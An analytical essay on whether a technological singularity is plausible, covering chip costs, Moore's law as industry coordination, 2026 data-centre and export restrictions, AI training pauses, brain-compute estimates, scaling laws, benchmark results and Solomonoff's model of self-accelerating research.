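Moravec estimated that the brain performs 10¹⁴ operations per second, and Kurzweil estimated 2 × 10¹⁶. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ and costs $30,000, so enough hardware to match Moravec's estimate already costs about $3,000, and enough to match Kurzweil's costs about $600,000. A 2,200-fold improvement would bring Kurzweil's figure below $300. If either estimate is right, conventional chips can become cheap enough, and their physical limits are not a reason to doubt the singularity. If single neurons compute far more than these estimates assume, as Vinge thought possible, those limits could stop improvement far short of what is needed.

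Kurzweil's date of 2045 requires far more, about 2 × 10²⁴ calculations per second for $1,000 by his formula. At the ceiling estimated here, $1,000 would buy less than 10¹⁷ calculations per second with 16-bit numbers, or about 10¹⁸ with 4-bit numbers. Conventional chips would fall short of his figure by a factor of more than a million, so his version of the argument requires a new kind of device within twenty years.

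## Political and social limits on the growth of computing

Physics and budgets allow computing to keep growing for some years. But growth also requires thousands of organisations to keep working towards it and the public to tolerate the results.

### A forecast that companies planned by

In IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?*, the historian Cyrus Mody calls Moore's law a human construct. Making a chip takes many steps, and changing one affects the steps before and after it. Suppliers of tools and materials therefore have to start work long before the chips that need them exist, often without knowing exactly what other firms are doing. A shared expectation about the next generation of chips gave them all the same target. Mody cites another historian, David Brock, who compares Moore's law to an act of Congress because the industry's leading institutions in effect agreed to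 keep it going.

Coordination became more important as chip makers gave up long-range research. In its early days Intel left basic research to companies such as IBM, and the industry later shifted much of this work to equipment suppliers, universities and governments. In 1987 American chip makers founded the research consortium Sematech, with the Defense Department paying about half its costs. The American industry drew up its first roadmap in 1992 and opened it to European and Asian companies in 1998. The international roadmap set targets for almost every part of the manufacturing process.

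The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, in *Knowing Machines*, shows how such expectations shaped the design of supercomputers. From the mid-1960s to the early 1980s, designers broadly agreed on how quickly speeds would rise, for example tenfold every five years, and the forecast came true partly because they believed it. The designer of the ETA10 told MacKenzie he had decided that it must be ten times as fast as its predecessor. Faster chips would give him a factor of about four, so he used several processors to get the remaining factor of 2.5. Designers also avoided exceeding the expected rate, since a faster machine would have been riskier and more expensive.

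Gordon Moore came to a similar view of his own law. Bits&Chips' *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future* quotes him as saying that it became "something that almost drove the semiconductor industry rather than just recording its progress".

### How much the forecast explains

Belief in Moore's law cannot be the main reason that computing became cheaper. In Nordhaus's data, the price of computing fell very quickly in the two decades before Moore published his forecast in 1965, and the slowest post-war decade, 1975–1985, came after it. MacKenzie himself says that many widely held predictions about technology fail, and that the material world helps determine which ones can come true. On The Technium, Kevin Kelly raises a related doubt about the speed curve that the US Air Force drew in 1953. He asks how the curve could have accounted for the secret work of the Soviet engineers who launched Sputnik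 on schedule, since they had no reason to plan by an American forecast.

The end of the international semiconductor roadmap offers a partial test. By 2016, according to HEXUS, only four companies still made leading-edge transistors. Semiconductor Digest reports that each kept its own roadmap secret and had little reason to compare it with its competitors'. The industry published the last shared edition in July 2016. That edition predicted that transistors would stop shrinking by 2021 because shrinking them further would not be profitable, according to MIT Technology Review.

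Chips kept getting denser after that. Nvidia's P100 of 2016 has about 25 million transistors per square millimetre, and its H100 of 2022 has about 98 million, a doubling every three years. That is slower than Moore's two years, but either harder physics or weaker coordination could explain the slowdown. Some coordination also continued. The IEEE, an engineers' association, took over the work, and IEEE (2022) still expected rapid scaling over the following five years. With so few companies left, the chip maker TSMC can also settle its plans directly with its main suppliers and customers.

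Progress survived the loss of the shared roadmap, but it still depends on investment and demand. Mody points out that if the world economy broke down or the market for processors vanished, firms would have neither the money nor the incentive to continue. Dependence on a few companies is also a political risk. TSMC makes most of the world's most advanced chips in Taiwan, which China claims, and a war or blockade there could raise the price of computing for years. Expectations could also slow progress, because suppliers who expected a plateau would invest less in the next generation of chips and so help to cause it.

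### Modis on societies that restrain themselves

Modis claims that societies check runaway growth without anyone consciously deciding to. His main example is deaths on American roads, which rose exponentially until the mid-1920s and then stayed close to 24 a year per 100,000 people for about sixty years, even as the number of cars grew. He thinks society tolerates a certain death rate and reacts when deaths rise above it. On this view, Ralph Nader's campaign for safer cars in the 1960s was a reaction to a temporary peak, and someone else would have led it if Nader had not.

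Modis explains opposition to nuclear power in the same way. Nuclear energy grew faster in the 1970s than coal, oil or gas had at the same stage, and environmentalists slowed it to a more normal pace. He compares the environmentalists to puppets of more fundamental forces. He also argues that population growth slowed mainly because rising living standards gave people things they would rather do than have children.

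The American road death rate is now about 12 per 100,000 people, half of what Modis thought society would maintain. He attributes the decline after 1980 to people flying instead of driving, but Americans now drive more than twice as many miles in total as they did in 1980. Safer cars, seat belts and laws against drunk driving are better explanations, and people adopted all of them deliberately. Modis also expected opposition to nuclear energy to fade as memories of the Fukushima accident did. Opposition has softened in some countries, but nuclear power's share of the world's electricity has fallen from about 17% in the mid-1990s to about 9%.

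His theory can't be used to predict anything about computing unless someone first specifies how much harm society will tolerate. Otherwise, he could call any plateau self-regulation after the fact. A weaker and more plausible claim is that people resist a technology more as it grows and its harms to them become visible. This claim doesn't assume that society has hidden wisdom, and the recent history of data centres provides a test of it.

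### Lanier's objection to inevitability

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist who helped pioneer virtual reality, objects to treating technology as a process that runs itself. *One Half a Manifesto* (Lanier, 2000) criticises people who believe that computers are improving so quickly that they will soon overwhelm humanity. He says this belief shares "a doctrine of historical predestination" with some of history's worst ideologies. In a later passage on the website Edge, he considers several ways that tiny robots might develop and concludes that people will be in control in all of them, "for better or for worse".

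The belief he attacks is more than a century old. According to Fisher and Severini, the American historian Henry Adams derived a "Law of Acceleration" from the rate at which coal output doubled, and later extended it to human thought. In 1909 Adams predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Kurzweil has since called the singularity our "destiny".

Lanier told UnHerd that how we describe a technology can affect our options for dealing with it. MacKenzie gives an example from the Cold War. Some people feared that more accurate missiles would make a nuclear first strike more attractive, but they thought greater accuracy was inevitable, so they did not oppose it. Their lack of opposition helped make missiles more accurate.

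Lanier's objection is a good answer to anyone who calls rapid growth inevitable, but it doesn't show that rapid growth is unlikely, because the people in control may choose to speed it up.

### The reply from rivalry

Defenders of the singularity reply that competition would keep anyone from stopping, an argument Vinge made in 1993. As Fisher and Severini summarise it, superintelligent machines would bring so great an advantage that people would do anything to build them first. A company or country that held back would lose its place to a competitor. Similar pressure helped to sustain Moore's law. IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* notes that a company that failed to keep up risked falling behind its competitors.

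The argument from competition is better than an appeal to destiny because it includes a motive for people to act. But companies have that motive only because they expect AI to be decisive and expect their competitors to keep going. Fisher and Severini argue that belief in transformative AI itself creates the pressure to be first. The pressure would weaken if companies began to doubt how much they would gain by winning, or if each could verify that the others had slowed down.

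### How a restriction affects exponential growth

Several restrictions in 2025 and 2026 allow a test of these claims, but a restriction can delay growth, reduce it or move it elsewhere. Suppose that the world's stock of AI computing grows 2.3-fold a year. If everyone stopped building for a year and then resumed at the old pace, the stock would remain one year behind, and so 2.3 times smaller than it would have been without the pause. If restrictions instead lowered growth to 1.8-fold a year, the stock would be (2.3/1.8)⁵ ≈ 3.4 times smaller after five years, and the gap would keep widening. If companies built the same data centres elsewhere, the total would not change.

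### Local opposition and the Texas pause

Data Center Watch, a research project, found that between May 2024 and March 2025 local opposition blocked American data-centre projects worth $18 billion and delayed others worth $46 billion. A project that fails in one place may reappear nearby. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a plan to bring a large data-centre site into the city. The developer then pursued the project outside the city limits, with power from the local utility.

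The Texas government went much further in 2026. *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them* (Cobler 2026) reports that on 3 August Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of all data centres that wanted to connect to the state's main grid, and halted new connections until the audit was complete. *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause* (Walton 2026) reports that the grid operator delayed its review of the requests, which totalled an estimated 474 gigawatts.

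This is more than five times the highest demand the Texas grid has ever met, and many of the projects will probably never be built. Kern (2026), in *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*, a commentary for OilPrice.com, quotes the chairman of the state's utility commission as saying that "a lot of that load will not actually come here".

In September Abbott told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for data centres as well. Scripps News' *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* reports that opposition had grown all year among both Democrats and Republicans because people worried about the grid, pollution and water. On 3 November Abbott lost his bid for re-election to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to keep data-centre approvals paused until legislators passed new laws.

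The environmental agency nevertheless resumed normal permit reviews in mid-November, more than three weeks before the grid operator was due to report its full findings. The first permit appears to have gone to SpaceX for a $24 billion data centre. FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* notes that Hinojosa plans an immediate moratorium when she takes office in January.

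Some construction continued during the pause. Kern finds that the projects going ahead have their own power and a committed customer. In September Oracle said developers had delivered six of the eight buildings at a huge campus in Abilene. Chevron is working on a plant to power a Microsoft data centre without the grid.

The pause therefore delayed projects that needed new grid connections by at least three months and gave others a reason to generate their own power. This can cost more, but electricity is only about a tenth of the cost of owning an AI chip, so the effect on the price of computing is small. There is no sign yet that the pause reduced the total amount of computing. A long moratorium under Hinojosa might reduce it, unless developers move to other states.

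The backlash fits the weaker version of Modis's claim, because opposition grew along with the number of data centres. But it worked through elections and government orders, which Modis considers less important than unconscious social forces.

### Export controls on chips

Rivalry between states can also restrict computing. Since October 2022 the United States has limited sales of advanced AI chips to China, though it has changed the rules repeatedly. In April 2025 it required a licence for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, and Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion. In August the US government agreed to allow H20 sales in return for 15% of the revenue. In December President Trump said he would allow sales of a much stronger chip, the H200, for a 25% share. At the time, the Chinese government was discouraging companies from buying American chips.

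In August 2026, Nvidia forecast revenue of $108 billion for one quarter, assuming no data-centre revenue from China. Its sales had still more than doubled in a year. As long as memory and packaging limit production, another buyer will usually take a chip that China does not. Export controls on chips have therefore mainly moved computing from China to other countries.

Export controls on manufacturing equipment have probably reduced the world's production of advanced chips. Chinese chip makers cannot buy the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns, so they make fewer advanced chips and spend more on each one. The controls also give China a strong reason to build its own supply chain, but nobody can yet say whether that will eventually make up for the lost production.

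### The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its reinforcement-learning training for two weeks after a serious safety incident. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its account, *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In late September OpenAI announced a broader pause of training and some other uses of its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. According to Reuters, OpenAI also shelved a model it had planned to release in October.

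The August pauses delayed some training runs without noticeably slowing the growth of computing. If the compute used in the largest training runs grows 4.6-fold a year, stopping all training for two weeks leaves it lower by a factor of 4.6^(2/52) ≈ 1.06, or about 6%. The pauses had a smaller effect because they covered only part of the training at two companies. They also restricted only how the companies used their computers, and neither company announced that it would stop buying chips or building data centres. Anthropic still spent heavily on computing in the quarter in which it paused some training.

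OpenAI's September pause could have a larger effect because the company set no end date. But OpenAI could use idle chips to run its older models for customers, and its competitors did not pause. Google announced a new flagship model, Gemini 4 Argon, within a week.

Some industry leaders also called for slower development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators may make AI safer, but having them does not by itself limit computing. An open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, added to the pressure but was not binding. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, suggested that the industry did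 not need to slow down together. These appeals have not visibly reduced or delayed the growth of computing.

The evidence only partly supports the argument from rivalry. Two leading competitors stopped valuable work without waiting for the others, so they were not determined to continue no matter what. But competition seems to discourage long pauses. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

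### The White House and capital spending

The US government has refused to slow AI. In September 2026 Trump said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". He and the heads of six technology companies then signed an accord on internal controls and outside audits, but it is voluntary and sets no limit on computing. Trump's policy removed one obvious way of restraining the AI boom, though it did not cause it. Congress stopped the American supersonic airliner and shrank Apollo's budget by withholding money. But private companies pay for most AI computing, so a government that wanted to halt its growth would have to forbid it.

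Those companies are spending much more each year. Tom's Hardware (2026), citing figures compiled by the *Financial Times*, reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned capital spending of about $725 billion for 2026, up 77% from $410 billion in 2025. In July, Amazon raised its plan to about $220 billion and Alphabet to $195–205 billion. Some of the money goes to warehouses and other things unrelated to AI, and part of the rest covers higher memory prices.

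These budget increases came despite export controls and earlier local opposition. The companies planned them before the Texas order and the training pauses, so they are not evidence of how investors reacted to either. Investors may have more power over the growth of computing than protesters have shown so far, because most of the recent growth in training compute came from larger budgets and longer runs.

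## Whether more computing yields more intelligence

Even if investors keep paying for more computing, the argument for a singularity holds only if that computing produces greater-than-human intelligence. Writers who defend this third premise usually start by comparing computers with brains.

### Estimates of the brain's computing power

Moravec raised his estimate twice. In the early 1970s he counted the brain's switching operations and got about 10¹² per second. In the mid-1980s he scaled up from the retina by the number of neurons, which gave 10¹³. In the 1990s he scaled up by volume, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and got 10¹⁴. Kurzweil's figure was 2 × 10¹⁶.

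Moravec also checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did the equivalent of about 3 × 10¹² operations per second, or 1/30 of that estimate. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, but the check is weak because nobody had measured that share.

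The most careful estimate comes from *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (Carlsmith, 2020), which the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith wrote for the funder Open Philanthropy after consulting more than 30 experts. Carlsmith gives most weight to a method that counts signals between neurons. The brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons, and each neuron fires about 0.1 to 1 times per second, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals per second. If a computer needs between one and 100 operations to reproduce the effect of each signal, matching the whole brain takes 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second.

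Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ is enough, and sees a less than 10% chance that the job takes more than 10²¹. He compares his method to counting the bricks in an old bridge. The count shows how many bricks are enough, but a better design might need fewer.

Carlsmith's range is wide because neuroscientists still cannot reliably measure how a neuron turns its inputs into outputs while an animal is behaving normally. Even the retina's computing needs are uncertain. Besides detecting edges and motion, which is all Moravec assumed it does, the retina anticipates motion and adapts to different lighting. Neural networks that predict its output use about 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ operations per second, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. Scaling this up to the whole brain gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ operations per second. Carlsmith treats this as weak evidence that his main range is too low, since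 the networks may use far more operations than the task requires.

### What a brain's worth of computing costs

Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, performs up to about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations per second with 16-bit numbers. In 2024 Nvidia's chief executive priced a Blackwell chip at $30,000 to $40,000. The table uses an assumed price of $35,000.

| Estimate | Operations per second | B200 chips | Cost |
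|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ | 0.04 | $1,600 |
| Carlsmith, best guess | 10¹⁵ | 0.4 | $16,000 |
| Kurzweil | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 9 | $310,000 |
| Carlsmith, top of main range | 10¹⁷ | 44 | $1.6 million |
| Carlsmith, less than 10% likely to fall short | 10²¹ | 440,000 | $16 billion |

Kurzweil's hardware forecast was too optimistic, since the amount of computing he specified still costs about 300 times the $1,000 he expected by about 2023. At the recent improvement of 49% a year, closing that gap would take another 14 years. But large companies could already afford the computing in any row of the table. Even 440,000 chips is less than a quarter of the number that Epoch AI projects for the leading AI supercomputer of 2030.

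These figures cover only arithmetic, but a brain also stores a great deal of information. Moravec allowed one byte for each of 100 trillion synapses, or 100 terabytes in total. A B200 has about 0.19 terabytes of fast memory, so storing that much would take more than 500 chips and cost about $18 million. By Moravec's estimates, memory now costs far more than processing. Slower kinds of memory cost much less, but the chip sits idle when a program has to wait for data.

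### Why matching hardware was never enough

In 2008 the American supercomputer Roadrunner reached 10¹⁵ operations per second, Carlsmith's best guess for the computing power needed to match the brain. In 2020 Japan's Fugaku, which cost about $1 billion, reached around 4 × 10¹⁷, above the top of his main range. Neither machine came close to human intelligence, because nobody had the software for it.

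Researchers have long disagreed about whether AI lacked computing power or theoretical breakthroughs. Moravec recalls that his adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, thought the computers of the 1970s were already fast enough and that the field needed breakthroughs. McCarthy joked that these would take two Newtons and three Einsteins. Moravec thought the computers were far too slow.

Chess shows how much software can change the hardware a task needs. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions per second. In 2009 Pocket Fritz 4, a program running on a mobile phone, won a tournament in Buenos Aires at grandmaster strength while examining fewer than 20,000 positions per second. Better software had cut the search roughly ten-thousandfold, so an estimate of the computing power a skill requires can be far too high as well as too low.

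Carlsmith points out another gap, between running an AI system and training it. AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing about five million games against itself. A person playing ten games a day would take nearly 1,400 years to play that many.

Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so a brain that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second performs about 10²⁴ by the age of thirty. The largest AI training runs of 2025 used around 10²⁶, a hundred times as many. The resulting models stored far more facts than any person remembers but still made mistakes that few adults would make. This is partly because evolution had already shaped the brain before birth, and nobody knows how much computing it would take to reproduce what evolution contributed.

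### The complexity brake

In 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves made the best-known case that software would hold AI back. In their article, *The Singularity Isn't Near*, they wrote that a singularity around 2045 would require smarter programs as well as faster computers, and that such programs required "a prior scientific understanding of the foundations of human cognition". *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), a blog post, reprints long extracts from the article and from Kurzweil's reply.

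Allen and Greaves expected this understanding to come slowly because of what they called the complexity brake. The deeper scientists look into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to describe it, and the more complicated their theories become. Breakthroughs also arrive irregularly. *Existential risk from AI*, an online collection of arguments, reproduces a passage in which they compare brain science with fusion and cancer research, where decades of effort have not produced steady acceleration.

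Allen and Greaves also considered ways to proceed without a theory of the brain. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* lists two: copying a brain from detailed scans, or building something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves argued that a scan is of little use to someone who doesn't know how the parts behave, and that AI research was far from building an equivalent and not improving exponentially. AI Impacts objects that they gave no measure of progress in either field. Without one, knowing that progress is slow and that much remains to be done is not enough to determine whether the goal is more than 34 years away.

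Kurzweil replied that the brain's design cannot be as complicated as Allen and Greaves implied. If every circuit were unique, describing them all would take hundreds of trillions of bytes. But he estimated that the genome, which specifies the design, contains only tens of millions of bytes after removing repetition. A design that small can produce about 100 trillion connections only by repeating the same patterns. Experience then adds most of the detail, as it can in a machine.

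This is a good answer to the claim that engineers would have to understand each circuit separately, but it does not show that the design is easy to find, because a short program can be very hard to discover. The genome also works only inside a living cell, which supplies much of the machinery for reading it.

Kurzweil expected the methods to come from neuroscientists learning how the brain's modules work and connect, and AI researchers copying the modules' functions. Ten years earlier, in the talk *The Singularity*, he had called it conservative to expect a complete map of the human brain, with mathematical models of every region, within 30 years, or by about 2031. In 2024 researchers published a wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many, so his forecast looks very unlikely to come true on time.

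### Thinking faster and thinking better

The psychologist Steven Pinker made a more general objection in 2008: "Sheer processing power is not a pixie dust that magically solves all your problems." He compared the singularity to the domed cities and jet-pack commuting of his childhood, which were easy to imagine but never arrived.

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the AI researcher Walsh (2016) quotes Pinker and develops the point with an example adapted from Vinge. A dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. In people, intelligence also depends on years of experience and training, and Walsh doubts that a higher clock speed could replace them.

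Walsh also points out that for some problems, the number of steps grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Suppose a planning problem with n yes-or-no choices takes 2ⁿ steps because the computer has to try every combination. A computer a million times as fast can handle only 20 more choices in the same time, because 2²⁰ is about a million. Walsh concedes that this is the worst case, and that AI programs usually look for good answers rather than perfect ones. People can't solve the worst cases either, so this limit does not rule out machines that are much better than people.

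Walsh expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years, so he accepted the conclusion of the third premise but denied that cheap computing was enough by itself. He also described how deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, had greatly improved speech recognition and computer vision. These gains came largely from more data and bigger networks, which needed more processing power.

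That success exposes a weakness in the dog example. Running the same program on a faster chip gives the same answers sooner, but developers can also use the extra speed to train a larger network on more data, producing a program that can do things the old one could not. For AI that learns, more computing therefore provides some of the experience and training that Walsh thought speed could not replace.

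### What deep learning has overtaken

Allen and Greaves were wrong that advanced software first required a science of cognition. Today's language models write programs and prove theorems, yet neuroscientists still have no detailed theory of how people do either. The developers wrote a general learning procedure, and the models acquired these abilities through training. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning, argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that researchers had repeatedly built their own knowledge of chess, speech or vision into programs, and that more general methods that could use more computing had then overtaken those programs.

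Moravec had noticed the pattern by 1998. When ordinary computers ran at ten million instructions per second, programs that read printed text relied on hand-designed detectors for parts of letters. Once computers passed 100 million, programs could learn unusual typefaces from examples. He predicted that companies would train programs on large computers at the factory, under human supervision, and then copy the results into huge numbers of cheaper machines, much as AI companies do now.

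Kurzweil's reply has therefore been more accurate about learning than about neuroscience. A short training program can produce a system with trillions of learned values, but AI researchers did not get that program from a map of the brain.

In 2022, experts still disagreed about how far this approach could go. Aaronson (2022), in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, describes an email debate over whether larger versions of the language model GPT-3 could eventually do all human intellectual work. Pinker and several others were more struck by GPT-3's blunders, Aaronson and Scott Alexander by its abilities. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* presents the optimistic view through an imaginary speaker, who treats size and training time as the key variables and notes that the largest network was then only a thousandth the size of the human brain.

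The software objection is still partly right. Researchers had to invent the transformer, the network design behind most language models, and more computing power alone did not give them that design. Language models have succeeded without a theory of the brain, but this does not show that the same methods will match every human ability.

### Scaling laws

Researchers have measured how much a language model improves with more computing. They train the model to predict the next token in a text and score it by its loss. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A perfect prediction has a loss of zero, and a loss of 2 means p was typically about e⁻² ≈ 14%.

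In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, found that the loss L fell smoothly as training compute C increased:

L = (C₀/C)^0.05

where C₀ is a constant. Ten times as much compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89, which lowers it by 11%. Halving it takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2²⁰ times as much compute, or about a millionfold.

This early formula treats all of the loss as reducible, but no model can predict text perfectly, since a sentence such as "My favourite colour is" can continue in many ways. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind therefore added a minimum, E:

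L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of values the model learns, D is the number of tokens it trains on, and A and B are constants. Only the last two terms, A/N^α and B/D^β, can be reduced. If developers divide their compute, C, between N and D in the best way, the reducible loss falls in proportion to C^(−αβ/(α + β)). Hoffmann and colleagues found α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, which gives an exponent of −0.15. Researchers at Epoch AI re-examined the data in 2024, found errors in the fit and estimated α at about 0.35 and β at about 0.37, which gives −0.18.

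The table shows the compute needed to halve the reducible loss. It also gives the time this would take if training compute grew 4.6-fold a year, as it has recently, or only as fast as chips get cheaper, at 49% a year.

| Scaling law | Exponent | Compute to halve | At 4.6-fold a year | At 1.49-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan, 2020 | −0.05 | 1,000,000-fold | 9 years | 35 years |
| Hoffmann, 2022 | −0.15 | 90-fold | 3 years | 11 years |
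| Epoch AI, 2024 | −0.18 | 50-fold | 2.5 years | 10 years |

The later figures look much better, but they apply only to the part of the loss above the minimum. Epoch AI estimated the minimum at about 1.82. For a model with a loss of 2.00, 50 times as much compute would halve the part above the minimum but lower the total only to 1.91, a reduction of less than 5%.

The revision also changed how developers train their models. Kaplan's results suggested using most extra compute to train larger models, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and training data should grow together. Their 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, outperformed a model four times its size trained with the same amount of compute.

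This makes data a possible bottleneck. If model size and training data grow in equal proportion, the data needed rises with the square root of the computing used. Meta trained the largest Llama 3.1 model on about 15.6 trillion tokens with 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. At that rate, the 10²⁹-operation run that Epoch AI projects for 2030 would need about 800 trillion tokens. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the usable stock of public human text is about 300 trillion tokens. Developers can reuse text, generate new material or let models practise on problems with checkable answers, but the scaling laws above do not show how well those substitutes work.

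### Ord's paradox and the reply

Toby Ord argues in *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) that these laws show very poor returns. AI improved quickly because developers increased their compute enormously, even though the laws predict only small gains from each increase. On this reading, recent progress is evidence of how much companies were willing to spend. Ord's argument fits the linear gains in chess and protein folding that Thorstad describes.

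The usual reply is that a small fall in loss can make a model much more useful, partly because loss is an average over all tokens, most of which take little reasoning to predict. Suppose that one token in a hundred depends on careful reasoning, and that a better model lowers the loss on those tokens from 3 to 0.5. The average falls by only 0.025, but the model has gone from usually getting the reasoning wrong to usually getting it right.

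Small gains in accuracy also add up over long tasks. If a model has a probability e of making a mistake at each step and cannot correct its mistakes, its chance of completing n steps is (1 − e)ⁿ. With a 1% error rate, it has an even chance of completing a 69-step task. Halving the error rate doubles that length to 138 steps, though the model's score on a test of single steps would rise only from 99% to 99.5%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), by Akshit Sinha and colleagues, makes this argument about language models.

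The arithmetic of long tasks refutes Ord only if mistakes on real tasks fall much faster than the loss does as compute grows. Halving the error rate only doubles the length of task a model can complete, so if that halving took a millionfold more compute, the returns would still be very poor.

There is some evidence that AI's abilities improve faster than its loss does. According to OpenAI, GPT-3.5 answered 70% of the questions correctly on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and GPT-4 answered 86%. The error rate more than halved, from 30% to 14%, with roughly ten times the training compute by outside estimates. Better data and other changes to the training also contributed, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of compute. Still, someone who applied the millionfold figure to exam results would have expected a much smaller improvement. Ord's argument therefore describes the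 loss well but is weaker as a forecast of what AI will be able to do.

### How fast algorithms improve

Better training methods let developers reach the same performance with less compute. Estimates of the pace vary a great deal:

| Study | Task | Time for required compute to halve | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, 2020 | Image recognition | 16 months | 1.7-fold |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022 | Image recognition | 9 months (range 4–25) | 2.5-fold |
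| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Language | 8 months (range 5–14) | 2.8-fold |

By the central estimate for language models, algorithms have improved faster than chip prices have fallen. Training compute grows 4.6-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency 2.8-fold, which together have the same effect as increasing compute about 13-fold a year. AI could therefore keep improving for a while even if hardware prices stopped falling.

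But the gains from better algorithms may depend on more compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues tested individual innovations in small models. The literature implied a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but their experiments and a survey of other innovations explained less than a hundredfold. Much of the rest came from the switch to transformers, whose advantage over the earlier design grows with compute, so small models benefit much less from it.

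This partly supports people who emphasise computing power, because some good ideas are useful only on large computers. It also means that progress in algorithms could slow when growth in training compute does, so we can't treat the two as independent.

### The capability index and the new benchmarks

Single benchmarks soon become too easy, so Epoch AI combines many of them into its Capabilities Index. The index uses the pattern of scores to estimate each model's ability and each test's difficulty together. GPT-4 (March 2023) scores 125.8 points, GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150, and GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) scores 167. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

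Abilities measured this way have risen roughly in a straight line while training compute grew exponentially. Whether this shows the diminishing returns Ord describes depends on the scale, because, as Walsh pointed out, exponential growth in intelligence becomes linear on a logarithmic scale. The index has no natural unit, so 14 points could represent a constant gain or a constant percentage gain. METR's time horizon, which has a natural unit, has grown exponentially over the same period.

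ARC-AGI-3 tests whether AI can cope with unfamiliar situations. Players enter small game-like environments with no instructions and have to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of the environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 63% in September. These results are strong evidence that AI can do more than repeat what it has seen in training.

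On the same day, Astra also scored 99.9% with different software, which used OpenAI-designed features to manage the model's working context. The change of software alone raised its score by 37 percentage points. The foundation treats the lower score as the fair comparison between companies and says it is not claiming that Astra has general human-level intelligence.

Progress in mathematics was just as fast. Tier 4 of Epoch AI's FrontierMath consists of research-level problems that can take specialists weeks. The best score was about 5% when the tier appeared in July 2025. QbitAI reported in September 2026 that Astra had scored 97.6% and then solved the one problem that no AI had solved before. The two scores come from different versions of the test, because Epoch AI corrected it in between after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. OpenAI also funded the original benchmark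 and had access to many of its problems. Neither the corrections nor OpenAI's involvement plausibly explains most of the increase.

Few mathematicians could match that score, so AI is arguably already superhuman at this kind of problem. But FrontierMath problems have definite answers that a computer can check, and developers can train models on millions of similar problems. Neither benchmark tests how well AI makes decisions that may take years to prove right or wrong, such as those in drug research.

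## Whether machine intelligence would speed its own improvement without limit

The fourth premise is that machines more intelligent than people would improve themselves so quickly that nothing could stop the process in time. I. J. Good called the resulting explosion unquestionable, but he gave no rates of improvement. Better machines can do more research, but each further improvement may also take more research than the last. Improvement speeds up only if the machines' capacity for research grows faster than the difficulty of the work.

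### Solomonoff's model

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, gave one of the earliest numerical models of the loop. He assumed that human researchers halve the cost of computing every four years. If equally capable AI programs doubled the size of the research community, he reasoned, the cost would halve every two years. Cheaper computing would then buy more AI researchers, who would lower the cost faster still. He wrote this as two equations:

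dc/dt = R · x

d(ln x)/dt = A · c

Here c is the size of the research community, counting people and machines, and x is the amount of computing a dollar buys. Both start at 1. R is the yearly spending on AI researchers, and A is set so that costs halve every four years while c stays at 1. If R is greater than zero, c goes to infinity at a finite date.

If R is 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys as much research capacity as the whole human community has. Solomonoff calculated that research capacity would then become infinite after about 4.6 years. With a tenth of the money it would take about 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21.5 years, which is less than five times as long as with the full amount.

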